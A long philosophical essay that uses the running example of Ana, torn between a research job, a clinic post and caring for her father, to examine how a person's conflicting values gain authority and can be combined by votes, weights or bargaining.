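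For Korsgaard, reason decides by adopting a principle. Carlsmith's *Choice and Practical Identity in Korsgaard's Ethics* explains her view that self-consciousness puts a distance between an impulse and the person's response to it. People have to choose the principles on which they respond, and must be able to will those principles universally. Someone who decided each case with no implications for any other would be fully identified with whichever impulse they were acting on, and would be what Korsgaard calls "a mere heap" of impulses.

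Ana's drink is therefore her own action if she acts on a principle that she can accept for other occasions like this one. "Just tonight" fails this test if she says it every night, but "a glass of wine is fine after a hard shift" may well pass. If she drinks on that principle on contented evenings, she is governing herself, even if her morning self disapproves. On a reluctant evening she drinks against the principle she accepts, so the action is hard to attribute to her as a whole.

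If an action is a person's own only when their constitution produces it, weak-willed and wicked actions seem to be nobody's, and it is hard to see how Ana could be responsible for her reluctant drinking. Korsgaard replies that unity comes in degrees. A badly governed city still acts, though less fully as one city, and the same is true of a badly governed person. On her view, Ana's drinking is a defective action but still Ana's own.

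The requirement to act only on principles one can will as universal laws rules out some options and leaves many open. The research post, the clinic and caring for her father are all morally permissible, so this requirement doesn't help Ana choose among them. Korsgaard argues that people also have *practical identities*, such as scientist, doctor or daughter, under which they value themselves and find their lives worth living. A practical identity gives a person reasons that morality alone does not, so as a daughter, Ana has reason to stay at home.

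Carlsmith objects that this only moves the problem to how Ana should choose between her identities. She has all three, and Korsgaard holds that whether to treat an identity as a source of reasons is up to the person. Ana can't settle the question by consulting her existing identities, because they are what she is asking about. Carlsmith's example is a businessman who meets a social worker and wonders whether he should care about the poor as she does. He can't find the answer by checking that he currently values money and the yacht club. More information may not help either, since he may know more about poverty than she does and still wonder how to value what he knows. If Ana instead just picks an identity, and picking it gives it value, she can't pick well or badly. But people who devote themselves to the poor usually think they chose the work because it was valuable.

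Carlsmith calls this the problem of the "empty self", a phrase Korsgaard also uses. Once Ana has stepped back from everything she values in order to choose among her values, she has nothing left to choose with. Korsgaard replies that people revise their identities continually and always act on some while revising others, so they are never empty. Carlsmith accepts this as a description from the outside but thinks it doesn't help someone in the middle of deliberating. He suggests that Korsgaard should admit there are some identities people can't set aside at will. Ana might try to stop caring that she is a daughter and find that she can't. She would then have something to reason from, but part of what has authority over her would not be up to her.

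### Speaking for oneself as a commitment

*My Three Selves* (Pettit, 2020) argues that when people say what they believe, want or intend, they usually commit themselves, inviting others to rely on them and accepting consequences if they don't live up to their words. On this view, if a relative asks Ana what she wants, her answer is usually a commitment rather than a report of something only she can observe.

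Pettit distinguishes three ways of communicating an attitude by the excuses that each leaves open if the person later acts differently.

| What Ana does | Example | Can she say her own mind misled her? | Can she say she changed her mind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports an attitude | "I think I may want to stop drinking." | Yes | Yes |
| Avows an attitude | "Stopping would be the best thing for me." | No | Yes |
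| Pledges an action | "I promise I won't drink tonight." | No | No |

Ana didn't rely on introspection when she avowed her desire, so she can't say that introspection misled her about it. She formed or strengthened the desire by considering what was good about stopping. Her authority about it is therefore practical, more like a person's authority to sign a contract than an eyewitness's authority about an accident. By speaking for themselves in this way, people build up a persona that they ask others to rely on and, if they are sincere, accept as their own. Pettit calls this persona the *personated self*. He distinguishes it from the *referenced self*, the agent whose experiences, attitudes and actions are linked over time, and from the *imputed self*, which is how other people see that agent.

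Pettit's account suggests a test for ranking desires, though he doesn't present it as one. A value has authority if the person has sincerely committed to it. If Ana has promised her sister that she won't drink tonight, feeling content that evening doesn't release her, because by promising she gave up the excuse of having changed her mind. If she had only avowed her wish to stop, she could still claim to have changed her mind. Pettit holds that she can't pledge to go on wanting to abstain, because people can pledge actions but not beliefs or desires, which properly depend on considerations that may change.

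A private resolution is a harder case. Thomas Hobbes argued that people cannot bind themselves by a promise to themselves, because they can release themselves from it. Pettit allows that people who have learned to make commitments to others can make similar, though perhaps not identical, commitments to themselves. But if Ana breaks her commitments to herself too often, she will no longer be able to claim that her word predicts her conduct, and she will begin to look like one of Frankfurt's wantons.

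The account has trouble with commitments that a person drifts into. Pettit says that people can commit "virtually", by failing to object to what others plainly expect of them. If Ana's family has always assumed that she will look after her father and she has never protested, she may have committed herself in this sense. But it would be odd to conclude from this that caring for him is what she most deeply values. Pettit can answer that such a commitment belongs to her personated self only if she has sincerely taken it on. But then her sincerity makes the value her own, and explaining sincerity seems to require an account like Watson's or Bratman's. Pettit's view works better as an explanation of why Ana's word deserves a special kind of respect. It also suggests that an interviewer who asks for her preferences may be inviting her to settle them.

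### When the rejected motive is the better one

All of these accounts give authority to something the person reflectively accepts. Nomy Arpaly, who described Emily's misery in her chemistry programme, challenges that assumption with a scene from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping a slave escape is theft from the owner, and his conscience torments him. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in, but when he meets two men hunting for runaways, he can't do it and lies to protect Jim. Afterwards he concludes that he was too weak to do the right thing.

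Watson's test depends on Huck's considered judgment, which seems to have been on the side of the slave owner. Frankfurt's depends on which motive Huck wanted to be moved by, and that was his conscience, not his loyalty to Jim. Both accounts appear to treat the best thing Huck does as something that merely happened to him. Arpaly thinks he deserves credit for it. She argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that Huck has come to see Jim as a person much like himself over their time together, and that this stops him from betraying Jim. He responds to the reasons that make his action right without recognizing them as moral reasons.

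A critic could say that Huck was just lucky, since a soft heart might equally have led him to protect a murderer. Arpaly answers that his reluctance isn't mere squeamishness, because it depends on what he has noticed about Jim. Defenders of reflective accounts can also separate credit from authority. Huck's good motive may reflect well on him even if he doesn't endorse it, just as a person's hidden malice may reflect badly on them. That distinction seems reasonable, but an outsider who respected only Huck's considered verdict would still have to help him hand Jim over.

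Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder suggested a different test in 1999. On their "whole self" theory, a person deserves more praise or blame for an action the better the motives behind it are integrated into their personality as a whole. A motive is well integrated if it is deep and doesn't conflict with other deep beliefs and desires, whether or not the person approves of it on reflection. To apply this to Ana's drink, one would ask how her wish for relief fits with the rest of her personality. It might be an isolated craving, or it might belong with a long-standing sense that her life leaves her no room to rest, which also shows in her friendships and in her envy of colleagues who take holidays. In the second case, she may be responding to a good reason that she overlooked in her morning resolution, even if wine is a poor way to get rest.

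### Whether authority requires unity

Many philosophers treat inner division as a defect to overcome. Frankfurt called ambivalence a disease of the will. Van Gils (2019) uses the name "Unification Ideal" for the view that people need to shape their practical identities into a harmonious whole before those identities can guide their decisions. *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously* objects that the ideal of wholeheartedness makes every conflict look like a character flaw, and recommends a kind of humility that accepts a multiple and precarious self. Brunning (2015), in *Integration, Ambivalence, and Mental Conflict*, likewise criticizes the ideal of a mind without conflict, whose supporters argue that division impairs agency and well-being.

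Gunnarsson's *In Defense of Ambivalence and Alienation* (2014) states the disagreement more precisely. He calls people ambivalent when two courses of action are both of fundamental importance to them and they can't reach an overall verdict, even the verdict that the two are equally good. The conflict must also be inherent, so that pursuing one course undermines the values behind the other. His example is an undercover agent who comes to care about both justice and life in the Mafia. Ana's conflict is milder, since research undermines family life only by taking up her time. Gunnarsson chose the severe kind because ambivalence is harder to defend there, and he thinks a defence that works for it will also cover milder conflicts.

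He distinguishes five responses, which are easy to apply to Ana's choice between the research post and her father:

- Under *rejection*, she takes the post wholeheartedly, and the reasons for staying at home no longer count for her at all.
- Under *transformation*, she finds a compromise, perhaps a smaller research job near her father's house, and embraces it wholeheartedly.
- Under *residual ambivalence*, she takes the post or the compromise but continues to regard what she gave up as a loss.
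- Under *division*, she pursues research and family as separate projects and stops trying to compare them.
- Under *radical ambivalence*, she pursues both while still trying, without success, to decide between them.

Frankfurt often seems to recommend rejection. According to Gunnarsson, most defenders of ambivalence defend only the residual kind. Their case is strong. If Ana takes the post and grieves over leaving her father, her grief shows that she still values him, and it would be strange to call the choice more her own if she felt nothing. David Velleman raises a psychological worry about wholeheartedness by discussing the "Rat Man", a patient of Freud's who both loved and hated his father. Velleman argues that the man became ill from repressing his hatred, not from having mixed feelings, so Frankfurt's remedy of pushing the unwanted attitude away resembles the cause of the illness. Frankfurt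 does describe people in his later lectures as protecting themselves from unacceptable desires by repression and inhibition.

Gunnarsson goes further and argues that in some cases only radical ambivalence allows a person to be true to themselves. He doesn't claim that it is the best response once morality, rationality and happiness are taken into account. He answers the charge that an ambivalent person would constantly undo their own work by imagining a man who is a policeman in Berlin on weekdays and a criminal in New York at weekends. The two lives express opposed values, but nothing the man does in one city undoes what he does in the other.

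Ana might manage something like this by spending weekdays in the laboratory and weekends with her father, but not with two full-time jobs in different places. Watson allows that a person's standpoint may contain conflicts that can't be resolved, but even he suspects that someone severely split between two standpoints has no standpoint at all. The defenders of ambivalence seem right that conflicting values can each have authority. However, their arguments don't show which of Ana's values should prevail when she can take only one option.

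### Whose values observers see in the "true self"

The philosophical tests rely on what readers find plausible about cases such as Huck's. Psychologists have studied similar judgments by asking ordinary people which of someone's conflicting motives belongs to that person's "true self", the person they really are deep down. The results suggest that observers tend to pick the motive they themselves approve of.

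George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe reported three studies in *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014). In one, participants read about people whose behaviour had changed for better or worse, such as a man who neglected his children and then became a devoted father. Participants were more likely to say the new behaviour reflected the person's true self when the change was morally good. In another study, about behaviour that American liberals and conservatives evaluate differently, participants' own values influenced what they took the person's true self to be.

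The remaining study is the most useful for comparing the philosophical accounts, because it separated what a person believes from what they feel. Some participants read about Mark, an evangelical Christian who believes that homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to men. Others read about a Mark who believes that homosexuality is acceptable but has negative feelings about it. People would side with Mark's considered belief in both versions if they thought like Watson, and with his feelings in both if they thought of the true self as raw feeling. Instead, liberals tended to find his true self in whichever side accepted homosexuality, and conservatives were less inclined to do so. It made little difference whether that side was a belief or a feeling.

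Newman, Julian De Freitas and Knobe followed this with five experiments in 2015. Earlier research had found that people's moral views affect whether they think someone is happy, deserves praise or has shown weakness of will. The new experiments suggested that these effects arise because people believe the true self is good. People are more likely to see weakness of will when someone abandons a good resolution than when someone abandons a bad one, apparently because they think only the first goes against the person's true self. An observer who disapproves of alcohol might therefore call Ana weak for drinking, while one who sees nothing wrong with it might think she has relaxed and become herself.

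De Freitas and colleagues later found this tendency in Russia, Singapore and Colombia as well as the United States, and among people who scored high on a measure of misanthropy. In *The True Self* (2017), Nina Strohminger, Knobe and Newman review this research and report that people judge both their own true selves and other people's to be good. They doubt that science could discover the true self as people ordinarily conceive of it.

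Most of these experiments used short descriptions of strangers, and people may judge someone they know well with more care. Strohminger and Shaun Nichols surveyed about 250 relatives of patients with dementia or another neurodegenerative disease, asking how much the patient still seemed like the same person. Changes in moral character mattered much more than memory loss, so people who know someone closely also treat moral traits as central to who the person is. But Strohminger and Nichols didn't ask which side of an inner conflict was really the patient's, or test whether relatives favour values they hold themselves.

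Any of the philosophical accounts could still be right despite these findings, since people can be biased about a question that has a right answer. But the findings are a reason for caution about Huck. Modern readers approve of his loyalty to Jim and disapprove of his conscience, so they would probably attribute the loyalty to the real Huck whether or not Arpaly's theory was correct. A fairer test is the reverse case, in which someone sincerely believes in racial equality but acts on a deep-seated contempt that he disowns. On Arpaly's approach, the contempt can count against him just as Huck's loyalty counts in his favour. A reader who credits Huck with his rejected motive but excuses this man for his is probably judging by whether the motives are good rather than by a general rule about which motives are a person's own.

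A relative who has to decide for Ana can use the same check. A brother who wants their father cared for may sincerely believe that deep down she is a devoted daughter, and a former supervisor may be just as sure she is a scientist. Before relying on that impression, each could ask what evidence from Ana's own judgments, policies and promises would persuade them that she preferred the option they like least.

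## Combining a person's values by votes or weights

More than one of Ana's values may have authority, but she can take only one option. She needs an *arbitration rule*, any procedure that turns the verdicts of several parts into one choice or ranking. One kind of rule counts how many values favour each option, as in a committee vote. Another adds up how strongly they favour it, as examiners add up marks.

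### A vote with no winner

Suppose Ana compares her options two at a time and prefers whichever ranks higher on more of her values. The research post beats the clinic on achievement and family. The clinic beats staying at home on achievement and service. But staying at home beats the research post on service and family. Whichever option she picks, two of her three values rank the same alternative higher.

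The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem for voters in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) calls it the "paradox of voting". Each voter can rank the options consistently while the majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This can happen because a different *coalition*, or set of parts that support the same option, wins each comparison.

If Ana makes the comparisons one after another and drops the loser each time, she reaches a decision, but the order of the comparisons determines which option she chooses.

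| First comparison | Winner | Next opponent | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| R against C | R | H | H |
| C against H | C | R | R |
| H against R | H | C | C |

The option she leaves out of the first comparison always wins. If the two job offers arrive in spring and her father falls ill in summer, she stays at home. If the research post comes up last, she takes it, even though her values and the options are the same.

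### Arrow's theorem inside one person

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. When there are more than two options, no rule that uses only the voters' rankings can meet all five of the following conditions.

| Condition | What it requires of the rule | What it means for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | It gives a result for every possible combination of rankings. | It would still work if staying at home came first for achievement, or the research post came first for service. |
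| Ordering | The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle. | Her overall preferences do not go in a circle. |
| Weak Pareto | If every voter ranks *x* above *y*, so does the result. | If R is better than C by all three values, she prefers R. |
| Non-dictatorship | No voter's strict preferences prevail in every case. | No single value always gets its way. |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The result for a pair depends only on how the voters rank that pair. | Her preference between R and H does not depend on how her values rank C. |

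A simplified case shows how these conditions conflict. Suppose Ana's rule also treats her three values alike and her three options alike. Independence then means that when two values favour one option over another and the third favours the reverse, the rule can use only that split to compare the two options. It must rank them as the two values do, as the third does, or as tied.

- If it sides with the two, her actual rankings produce the cycle above.
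- If it sides with the one, they produce the same cycle in reverse.
- If it declares a tie, it fails for other rankings. Suppose service ranks the options C, R, H, while achievement and family both rank them R, H, C. Then R ties with C and C ties with H, so R should tie with H. But all three values rank R above H, so by weak Pareto R must come out ahead.

Arrow's proof covers rules that treat values unequally as well. They fail too, unless one value always prevails.

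Economists had usually worried about this for groups. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, applied the theorem to individuals by treating a person's criteria for judging options as the voters. He argued that we should expect circular preferences when those criteria conflict, and that utility theory therefore cannot reflect many people's preferences even approximately. A utility scale gives preferred options higher numbers. No such scale can represent Ana's majority preferences, because R's number would have to be higher than C's, C's higher than H's, and H's higher than R's.

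In *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, Kavka (1991) examined the common assumption that one person's choices are much easier to understand than a group's. If a person's choices satisfy certain consistency axioms, an economist can measure their values on a utility scale and explain their actions as attempts to maximize utility. The assumption is reasonable for a person who already has one ranking, but Ana's problem is how to form one.

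Some of Arrow's conditions are more plausible for one person than for a group, and others are less so. James Buchanan objected that Arrow should not expect a group to be as consistent as an individual, but that objection doesn't apply when the chooser is an individual. Non-dictatorship is easier to give up within one person. A dictator overrides other people, whereas Ana might reasonably decide that family always comes first and that her other values only break ties. List proves a related result in *Intradimensional Single-Peakedness and the Multidimensional Arrow Problem* for groups that rank policies separately by growth, employment and ecological sustainability. Even if people's rankings on each dimension are well behaved, any rule that meets conditions like Arrow's makes one dimension dominant. List thinks this is defensible when the members agree on which dimension matters most. Ana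 could decide which of her values matters most, but a strict order of priority is harsh in practice. If family came first, the smallest benefit to her father would outweigh helping any number of patients.

Independence is also open to doubt. The *Borda count* violates it. This method gives an option three points for each value that ranks it first, two for each that ranks it second and one for each that ranks it last. Each of Ana's three options gets six points, so they tie. Suppose she comes to see the clinic as a lesser achievement than staying at home. The totals become 7 for H, 6 for R and 5 for C. H now beats R, although all three values rank those two options as before.

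One defence of independence in elections is that rules like this one encourage voters to dishonestly rank a rival last. Borda is said to have replied that his scheme was for honest people. Ana has less reason to worry because her values don't vote strategically, although she might exaggerate her contempt for the clinic to get the answer she hopes for. A third option's position can also be informative. If the clinic ranks between R and H on achievement, this suggests, but doesn't prove, that the gap between them is large.

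### Whether values can change their minds

Susan Hurley argued in 1985 that Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to moral values. Her argument rests on *supervenience*, the idea that one option can't be better than another if the two are alike in every factual respect. So the facts about Ana's options, including how many patients the clinic has and how far it is from her father, determine how the options rank by service. But the unrestricted domain condition requires a rule that would still work if service ranked those same options in any other way. A voter can change their mind about unchanged candidates, but a moral criterion cannot "change its mind" in this way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Hurley's point. A rule for combining values therefore doesn't need to handle different rankings of the same options, and Arrow's proof doesn't work without the unrestricted domain condition.

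The argument works well if "service" names a standard, such as the good an option does for patients, but less well if it names a motive. Ana's ambition could come to favour the clinic even if the clinic stayed the same, perhaps after she read a biography of a country doctor. The parts of a person include motives as well as values, so Hurley's argument defends only some of the rules someone might use to combine them.

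It also matters who needs the rule. Arrow wanted one that people could adopt before they knew anyone's preferences. Ana knows how her values rank her options and only has to combine those rankings. An economist or a hospital that wants one procedure for everybody is in Arrow's position. Binder (2014), in *Plural identities and preference formation*, gives this as a reason to keep the unrestricted domain condition when studying individuals, since the procedure should work for people with different sets of values. (She also finds that similar problems arise when values leave some options unranked.)

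A critic of Hurley could point to later theorems that consider only one set of rankings, so no value's ranking ever has to change. These theorems replace independence with a condition called *neutrality*, which requires the same overall verdict on two pairs of options if the same values line up in the same way on both. Suppose achievement and service favour one option and family favours the other. Under neutrality, the verdict can't depend on whether Ana's family would lose one Sunday lunch or ten years of her company. Hurley's appeal to the facts is, if anything, stronger here, because the size of the loss is a fact about the options and clearly matters. Neutrality is therefore much less plausible for a person's values than Arrow's conditions are.

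Voting also works better when the possible rankings are limited. Suppose Ana has taken the research post and is deciding whether to work five, four or two days a week. Achievement favours as many days as possible, family favours as few as possible, and service favours four, then five, then two. These rankings are *single-peaked*, which means that the options lie along a line and, for each value, get steadily worse on either side of its favourite. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting then gives a consistent ranking if the number of voters is odd, and that the median voter's favourite wins. Here four days wins, because family and service prefer it to five, and achievement and service prefer it to two.

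Ana's rankings in her original choice are not single-peaked. When rankings of three options are single-peaked, the option in the middle of the line never comes last. But R, C and H each come last on one of her values, so none of them can be in the middle. Voting may therefore help a person decide how far to go in one direction but be no use in choosing between different kinds of life.

### What weights add, and what they cost

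Arrow's theorem covers rules that use rankings but not strengths of preference. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, because nothing in two voters' minds determines how large one's gain must be to make up for the other's loss. Amartya Sen later showed that measuring how strongly each voter feels doesn't avoid the impossibility unless we can also compare those strengths between voters.

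Such comparisons look more promising within one person. Ana can ask herself whether the extra patients matter more to her than the extra evenings with her father, and she appreciates both. The shared value signal in the experiment on dieters also gives some support to the idea that people put different values on a common scale, though it does not show how much weight health deserved.

Suppose Ana gives each option a score out of ten for each value, multiplies the scores by weights and adds them up.

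| | R | C | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Service | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| Family | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| **Total with equal weights** | 16 | **17** | 15 |
| **Total with achievement at 1.5** | **21** | 20 | 15 |
| **Total with family at 1.5** | 18 | 17.5 | **20** |

Weighted totals remove the cycle, because numbers can always be put in order. But small changes in the weights can make any of the three options win. With the other two weights at 1, research overtakes the clinic once achievement's weight passes 1.25, and staying at home takes the lead once family's weight passes about 1.22. Few people could say confidently whether achievement matters to them 1.2 or 1.3 times as much as service.

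Equal weights aren't neutral either. Giving achievement a weight of 1.5 has the same effect as keeping its weight at 1 and scoring it out of 15 instead of 10. So equal weights make sense only if Ana has decided that a point of achievement is worth as much to her as a point of family. She might try to avoid that decision by rescaling each value's scores so that its worst option gets 0 and its best gets 10. The totals are then about 13.3 for research, 16 for the clinic and 13.8 for staying at home. The clinic still wins, but staying at home has overtaken research only because she rescaled the scores.

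The result also depends on how finely she divides her values. If she splits family into duty to her father and love of home, and gives each the scores she gave family, staying at home (H) wins with 25 points against 20 and 18. In the majority vote, H would still beat R and R would still beat C, but C would now only tie with H, leaving H as the only unbeaten option.

Grades require less precision than weighted scores. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki showed that rules based on grades such as "good" or "poor" can avoid Arrow's result without measuring how far apart the grades are. One such rule ranks options by their median grade. If we treat Ana's scores as grades, the medians are 6 for the clinic, 5 for staying at home and 4 for research. Because the rule doesn't add grades together, the step from 4 to 5 need not be as large as the step from 9 to 10. But a grade still has to mean the same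 thing for each value. If "good" is much easier to earn for achievement than for family, the grades may give her no more information than the rankings did, and a problem closely related to Arrow's returns.

### Who sets the weights

If one of Ana's values sets the weights, the calculation only restates that value's preference. Letting all three set the weights together does no better. Suppose they vote on the three weightings in the table, each ranking the weightings by the options they select. Equal weights select C, extra weight for achievement selects R, and extra weight for family selects H, so the vote on weightings produces the same cycle as the vote on options. Ana could instead let each value propose a double weight for itself and then average the proposals. That gives equal weights and selects C, but averaging already assumes that the three proposals deserve equal weight.

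List notes a similar difficulty in politics, where people often disagree about the priority of issues at least as much as about the best policy on each. Political parties can campaign on their priorities and let an election decide, but Ana has no separate electorate to appeal to.

She could infer the weights from her own behaviour. An economist could ask her about many pairs of options and look for the weights that best fit her answers. But those weights would describe what tends to control her choices, and they might differ between the laboratory and her father's table, so a relative can't treat them as her considered priorities.

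A better answer is that Ana sets the weights herself, by making judgments that don't belong to any one part. She might ask how many extra evenings with her father would make up for losing one published paper. If she can answer this and similar questions consistently, she has a common unit. If she can't, she could still settle the weights by adopting one of Bratman's self-governing policies.

This answer changes the purpose of the calculation. If Ana can already make overall judgments about trade-offs, she arbitrates by making them, and the totals only record the results. The calculation is still useful, because she can apply weights from easy cases to a hard one and may discover that her judgments are inconsistent. But she may also find that the totals favour the clinic and feel sure they are wrong. She would then have to decide whether to trust the easy cases or her reaction to the hard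 one, and she can't settle that by weighting. Some comparisons may not be open to her at all. Joseph Raz, whom Binder cites, argued that for many people, ranking their children against sums of money is inconsistent with being a parent.

### Whether people's choices really go in circles

If May's argument is right, people's preferences will sometimes be circular. In an experiment on hypothetical marriage partners, he had each participant compare every pair of candidates once, and he counted the participants whose answers formed a cycle. He explained the cycles by people's tendency to prefer whichever candidate is better by more criteria, as Ana did when she counted votes. But someone who makes each comparison only once might also give circular answers by mistake, or because they hardly care which of two candidates they choose.

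In 1969 Amos Tversky tried to get better evidence by repeating the same questions. He selected 8 of 18 volunteers who seemed prone to circular choices, and had each choose between every pair of five gambles 20 times. He counted a person as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it more than half the time. Some people's majority choices formed cycles, and psychologists have cited the study ever since as proof that preferences can be circular.

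In 2011, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued in *Transitivity of Preferences* that this method repeats Condorcet's paradox inside one person. They imagine a student who keeps offering his adviser a choice between two of three meeting places. She picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each 20 times out of 30. She seems irrational until she explains that she always picks the closer place. Her Monday, Wednesday and Friday classes are each next to a different one, so her ranking changes from day to day but is consistent within each day.

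Ana could produce the same record. Suppose she follows achievement in the laboratory, service on the ward and family at her father's table, and a researcher questions her equally often in each place. She would choose R over C, C over H and H over R, each two-thirds of the time. The researcher would report a circular preference, but Ana never had one at any moment, because she used a different ranking in each place.

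Regenwetter and colleagues therefore use a different test. Write P(*x*, *y*) for the share of occasions on which a person chooses *x* over *y*. If the person has a consistent ranking on every occasion, *x* must rank above *y* and *y* above *z* at the same time on at least P(*x*, *y*) + P(*y*, *z*) − 1 of them. On all of those occasions *x* also ranks above *z*. It follows that

P(*x*, *y*) + P(*y*, *z*) − P(*x*, *z*) ≤ 1.

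The adviser just passes, since ⅔ + ⅔ − ⅓ = 1. A colleague would fail if they chose the first place over the second 90% of the time, the second over the third 90% of the time, and the first over the third only 70% of the time, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which exceeds 1. Yet the colleague's majority choices look consistent, so Tversky's method would not detect a problem.

When Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed Tversky's data, six of his eight participants broke the inequality at least once, but only one by more than chance could easily explain. They also reanalysed 107 data sets that pooled many people's answers, including May's. Twelve broke the inequality, four of them significantly, which is about what chance would produce. They then ran their own version of Tversky's experiment with 18 students not selected in advance. Each student made 818 choices, including 20 between every pair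 of gambles in each of three sets. One student broke the inequality significantly, in two of the sets. The other 52 of the 54 results were compatible with consistent rankings that changed from time to time. In simulations, the test caught about 77% of the rival patterns they tried, so the small number of failures is not just due to a weak test.

These results considerably weaken the claim that experiments have proved people's preferences circular, but they don't show that preferences are never circular. If half of a group preferred R to C, C to H, and H to R, and the other half had the reverse preferences, every pair would split 50–50. The pooled data would then pass the test even though everyone in the group had circular preferences. Regenwetter and colleagues admit that a mixture of circular preferences might also fit their data, though they think their simpler explanation is preferable.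 Birnbaum (2020) goes further in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, warning that tests of this inequality can lead to false conclusions when people differ in their true preferences or make random errors. A better method is to ask the same person the same questions again and see whether the same cycle recurs. When researchers have done this with gambles, very few people have repeated a cycle.

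Regenwetter and Popova (2011), in *Consensus with oneself*, checked each person's repeated choices for cycles and for disagreements between voting rules. They note that people's choices between the same two options can fluctuate dramatically within a short time, and that researchers often treat the more frequent choice as the "true" preference. That can be misleading even without a cycle. Suppose Ana ranks her options R, C, H on three days and C, H, R on two. By majority, R beats each of the others three days to two. By the Borda count, which here gives 3, 2 and 1 points for first, second and third place, C wins with 12 points against 11 for R and 7 for H. An observer summarising her week would have to choose between the two rules, and her rankings alone give no reason to prefer either.

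Some economists think that circular preferences can be reasonable. Butler and Blavatskyy (2019), in *The voting paradox … with a single voter?*, discuss people who compare risky options by asking which is more likely to turn out better. Take three lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes. The first pays 2, 4 or 9, the second pays 1, 6 or 8, and the third pays 3, 5 or 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with a probability of 5/9. Someone who always picks the likelier winner therefore follows a clear rule and has circular preferences. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, tested 11 sets of three lotteries built on this principle on 100 people to see whether their choices would cycle. They found some apparent cycles, which Birnbaum disputes.

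The usual objection to circular preferences is that they can be costly. If Ana preferred H to R, C to H and R to C, she might pay a little for each exchange and end up poorer, with the research post she started with. Many people also seem to regard inconsistency as a mistake by their own standards. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked participants which axioms they wanted their choices to satisfy, then had them choose between lotteries in ways that might violate those axioms. Many participants wanted to follow the axioms and revised the choices that violated them.

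Ana could do the same by reversing one of her three majority verdicts. If she decides that the clinic is better than the research post, her ranking becomes C, H, R. If she decides that staying at home is better than the clinic, it becomes H, R, C. If she decides that the research post is better than staying at home, it becomes R, C, H. All three revisions make her equally consistent, but each leads her to choose a different life.

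## Bargains and vetoes between parts of a person

Ana could look for an arrangement that serves each of her values well enough, instead of choosing the option with the most votes or the highest total. Economists have a theory of such arrangements between people, and several writers have applied it to the parts of one person. Here, the parts "agree" when Ana adopts such an arrangement.

### Dividing ten free hours

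Suppose Ana has taken the research post and has ten free hours a week, which she can spend on extra research or with her father. Every hour of research is worth the same to her career part, and every hour with her father is worth the same to her family part. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that two bargainers should choose the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains. Each gain is measured from the bargainer's *fallback*, which is what they get if they reach no agreement. If *u* is what a party gets from an agreement and *d* is its fallback, the rule is to maximize

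(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂).

If Ana would waste all ten hours without an agreement, each part's fallback is zero. If career gets *x* hours, the product of the two parts' gains is *x*(10 − *x*). This is largest when *x* is 5, so each part gets five hours.

Suppose that when Ana doesn't plan her week, she spends four of the hours on work email and wastes the other six. Career's fallback is then four hours, and family's is still zero. The product becomes (*x* − 4)(10 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is 7. Career gets its four fallback hours plus half of the remaining six, and family gets three. Research is no more important to Ana than before. Career gains two hours because her unplanned time goes to email rather than to her father, which doesn't give career a better claim to them.

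Nash proved that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions. It leaves no available improvement unused, and it treats parties in identical positions identically. The outcome does not change if a party measures its gains in different units, or if agreements the parties would not have chosen are removed.

Because of the condition about units, Ana doesn't have to decide how many points of achievement are worth a point of family, as she did with weighted totals. Multiplying all of career's scores by 1.5 multiplies every product by 1.5, so the same agreement still has the highest product. But for the same reason, the result doesn't reflect that her father matters far more to her than her research does. She could account for this by giving the parts unequal bargaining weights, but she would then have to choose the weights.

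The condition about removed agreements is easier to doubt. Suppose her father tires easily and gains nothing from more than six hours of company a week. Nash's rule still gives each part five hours, since that division remains possible. A rival rule by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky keeps each party's gain in proportion to the most it could gain, so it would give career 6.25 hours and family 3.75. The parts can't easily bargain over which rule to use, because each would favour the rule that gives it more.

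### What happens if the parts don't agree

When people bargain, there is usually a fact about what the fallback is. If a union and an employer can't settle, for example, it may be a strike. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply Nash's rule to someone who is unsure which moral theory is correct, with the theories as the bargainers. They note that this bargaining is "only metaphorical", so there may be no fact about what would happen without an agreement. Their possible fallbacks include the worst available result for each theory, a lottery over the options the theories rank highest, and doing nothing. Ana's ten hours are split five and five if the fallback is the worst results or an even lottery, and seven and three if it is doing nothing.

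Ana's case differs from theirs because doing nothing has a definite result, four hours of email. That may help an observer predict how she will spend her week if she gets through it without making a decision, but it doesn't make the split fair.

*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) gives each moral theory's representative a share of the person's resources in proportion to the person's confidence in that theory. By analogy, Ana could start by giving each part five hours a week, then look for trades between them. If she has a grant deadline in March and her father has an operation in June, career could get more hours in March and family more in June. The default no longer affects the result, but Ana has to decide the initial shares.

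Bargainers also need to know which decisions to settle together. Suppose that for Ana, going to a conference in March is worth 10 to career and skipping it is worth 1 to family, while nursing her father in June is worth 10 to family and working through June is worth 1 to career. Nash's rule is to toss a coin when there are only two options and each part's fallback is its worst result. If Ana tosses a separate coin for each month, each part gets 5.5 on average. If she settles both months together, she goes to the conference and nurses her father, and each part gets 10.

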